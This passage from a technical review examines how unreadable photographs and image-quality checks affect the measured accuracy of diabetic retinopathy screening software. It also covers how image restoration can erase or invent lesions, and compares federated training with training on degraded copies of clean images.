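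Unreadable photographs also remained common in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled patients after Google's system had screened 600,000 people there. Expert graders could not grade the photographs of 596 of the 4,537 patients (13%). The system's sensitivity for the two most severe stages was 97.0%, but that figure can only cover patients whose photographs the experts could grade. If severe disease was as common among the other 596 patients as among the gradable ones (3.7%), about 22 of them had it.

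### Why refusing images makes a system look better

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for a worked example. Staff at ten Danish general practices photographed 183 patients, and older image software, not a deep network, checked the photographs for red spots on the retina. An eye clinic then examined the same patients. Of the 336 eyes analysed, 19 had diabetic retinopathy.

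The software's own check rejected no photographs, but specialists judged 62 of the 336 unreadable. Excluding these raised sensitivity from 14 of 19 diseased eyes (73.7%) to 12 of 15 (80.0%), although the software was unchanged. The exclusion removed two diseased eyes that the software had detected and two that it had missed. With only 19 diseased eyes, the rise could also be due to chance.

Suppose a practice had actually refused those 62 photographs. The effect on patients would depend on what happened next:

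| What happens to the 62 photographs | Diseased eyes referred | Healthy eyes referred | Eyes without a result that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software reads them | 14 of 19 | 31 of 317 | 0 |
| The practice refuses them and nobody follows up | 12 of 19 | 29 of 317 | 62 |
| The practice refuses them and refers every patient | 16 of 19 | 87 of 317 | 62 |

Twenty of the 183 patients would have no result for either eye. If nobody followed them up, the practice would find fewer diseased eyes than without the quality check, although the published sensitivity would be higher. Referring everyone would find the most disease but nearly triple the number of healthy eyes sent to the clinic.

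There is a simple break-even point. Let *s* be the system's sensitivity on the images that the check would refuse, and *f* the share of refused patients who later get a proper examination. A check then finds more disease than it loses only if

$$f > s$$

In the Danish data *s* is 2/4, or 50%, so more than half of the refused patients would have to attend follow-up. At Temple, the follow-up appointment rate was 58% for primary-care patients and 80% for eye-clinic patients. Four eyes are too few for a firm estimate of *s*. The rule also ignores one advantage of a check, which is that patients without a result know they have not been cleared, whereas a false all-clear may keep them away for years.

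Some people with unreadable photographs have retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% had unreadable photographs again. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* studied 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients who had an eye examination within a year of an unreadable image. About a third had some retinopathy. Few had a form that threatened their sight, and the researchers concluded that such forms were not much more common than among other patients.

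Many accuracy studies leave out people whose images cannot be graded. Bawankar and colleagues excluded inconclusive images and counted a patient as long as one eye was readable, so disease in the other eye could go unnoticed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared two commercial systems only on photographs that both had accepted, which, according to the paper, prevented a fair comparison of how they handle poor images. A site with an old camera needs that comparison, and it also needs to know what share of its own photographs each system would refuse.

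### What restoration can and cannot do

Restoration software tries to turn a degraded image into a clean one. Denoising removes random speckle, and super-resolution produces an image with more pixels and sharper edges. Developers usually train both on pairs of images, made by damaging good ones. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Blind Image Super-Resolution*, use this recipe:

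$$x = \left((y \otimes k)\downarrow_s + n\right)_{\text{JPEG}_q}$$

The software blurs the good image *y* with a blur pattern *k*, shrinks it by a factor *s*, adds noise *n* and compresses the result at JPEG quality *q* to produce the damaged image *x*. The network learns to reproduce *y* from *x*.

Restoration can reduce mismatch loss. In the earlier normalisation example, blur cut the response to a real edge from 18 to 9, and a network trained on sharp films missed the edge. Software that restores the response to about 18 lets the same network detect the edge again. But boosting faint edges also boosts similarly fine noise, so restoration works less well on images that are both blurred and noisy.

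Restoration cannot undo information loss. In the earlier example of a bone patch, a coarse detector recorded 100 both for healthy bone and for a crack with values of 80 on the left and 120 on the right. Suppose that 5% of such pixels in the training images hide a crack, and nothing nearby gives it away. A restoration network that minimises the average squared error will output the average of the possible originals:

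- left side: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 80 = 99
- right side: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 101

It puts a faint step of 2 levels in every patient's image, where a real crack has a step of 40, so in effect it erases the crack.

A generative network produces one realistic original instead of an average, so it invents cracks as well as erasing them. Over 1,000 such patches, 50 of them cracked, it would draw about 50 cracks in random places. Only two or three would be real, and about 47 real cracks would disappear. In practice the surrounding pixels often hold some clue, so the errors would be less extreme, but a doctor can't tell from the restored image which details are guesses.

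Such errors barely change image similarity scores. If restoration erases a lesion of nine pixels that was 20 levels brighter than its surroundings, and reproduces the rest of a 240 × 240 image perfectly, the mean squared error is 9 × 400/57,600, or 0.06. That gives a PSNR of 60, far better than the 34.8 for the strongly blurred wrist X-rays. Researchers therefore need to measure diagnostic accuracy after restoration, and measure it separately for small lesions.

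The pose experiment by Lim and colleagues did measure performance on the final task. Simply enlarging the coarse photographs recovered almost all the lost accuracy, which fits a gain from reduced mismatch. However, the task was not medical, and enlarging is the mildest form of restoration because it carries little risk of introducing false detail.

A fair medical test would compare three options on the same degraded images: the clean-trained network alone, the same network after restoration, and a network retrained on degraded images. If retraining does as well as restoration, restoration is mostly useful to a hospital that has bought software it cannot retrain. Restoration might also help a small site that trains its own model, because Turgeman and Tirer's results suggest that suitable processing reduces the number of labelled images a network needs.

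### Federated training of restoration software

Moser and colleagues trained super-resolution networks with federated averaging. They divided 800 everyday photographs among 4 to 16 simulated users and gave each user one defect (blur, noise or JPEG compression) or none. The networks then had to enlarge test photographs fourfold, including photographs with several defects at once. These are the PSNR scores of the smaller network on one test set, for a single model with access to all the data and for 16 federated users:

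| Defects in the test photographs | All data in one place | 16 federated users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.86 | 24.70 |
| Blur | 24.90 | 23.99 |
| JPEG | 23.45 | 23.17 |
| Noise | 22.53 | 20.31 |
| Blur and noise | 22.43 | 22.58 |
| All three | 21.92 | 21.52 |

Federated training did nearly as well on clean and compressed photographs but much worse on noisy ones, where the gap of 2.2 means a squared error about two-thirds larger. The researchers also varied how common each defect was in training. Having few noisy or compressed photographs lowered scores on almost every kind of test image, while having few clean or blurred ones mattered less. This result is a reason to keep noisy sites in the federation, although the scores measure only image similarity.

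In the experiment, software damaged the photographs, so every simulated user also had the good originals. A clinic with an ageing scanner has only the damaged images, with no good versions to use as training targets. Some methods learn from separate collections of good and bad images instead of pairs, but Moser and colleagues warn that the generative networks these methods rely on can add artefacts. Sites with good images could train a restoration network without the clinic, but they would have to guess the defects in its images.

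### Degraded copies at the clean sites

If sites with clean images can degrade them realistically, they can skip restoration and train the diagnostic network directly on the degraded copies. The accurate labels still apply to these copies, and no images or parameters need to leave the clinic.

In experiments described earlier, training on images with simulated damage recovered about half of the lost performance on heavily compressed mammograms and more than half on low-dose scans of lymph nodes. The test images in both studies were also simulated, but networks trained to outline organs on simulated low-dose CT scans also did better on real ones.

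The benefit depends on guessing the defect correctly, since in MedMNIST-C the wrong kinds of damage helped less than half as much as the right kinds.

A poor-quality site could remove much of the guesswork by imaging a phantom, a test object whose structure is known exactly. The blur of a sharp edge and the speckle over an even area show how the machine degrades an image, and the measurements contain no patient data. A clean site would then blur its images to match and add the missing noise. The variances of independent noise add, so if the noise in the clean site's images already has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels and the poor-quality site's has 6, the software has to add noise of √(6² − 2²), or about 5.7 levels.

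A phantom does not move, cough or lie at an angle, so scanning one gives no information about positioning or motion. The copies also keep the clean site's mix of diseases and body types, because they come from its patients. If the retinal federation of Mohan Raj and colleagues gained mainly from the Indian patients and cameras in its data, JPEG copies of Chinese and American photographs would not have replaced the Indian ones.

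### Which remedies could replace federated training

Training on degraded copies of clean images is the closest alternative to federated training, because it also reduces mismatch loss and gives the poor-quality site a model trained on many images. It is probably better to try first when the defect is easy to measure, such as compression, coarse sampling or steady detector noise. Federated training is better when the defect is hard to imitate, or when the site's patients and equipment differ from the clean sites' in other ways. Clean sites can also combine the two by adding degraded copies to their local training.

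Restoration is also an alternative to federated training, but a less convincing one, because it addresses the same mismatch and risks altering lesions. It is mainly useful when nobody can retrain the network.

Better acquisition complements federated training because it captures detail that no shared model can supply. It also changes how a site's images look, so after replacing a machine, the site should test the shared model again and perhaps retrain its own part of the model.

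Quality checks also complement federated training, but the two interact. A shared model that has learned from a site's poor images will be more sensitive on them, which raises *s* in the break-even rule and weakens the case for refusing them. A check designed for a network trained on clean images would keep turning away patients whom the new model could diagnose. The federation should therefore reset the check for each new model, using images from the poor-quality site, including those the old check refused.
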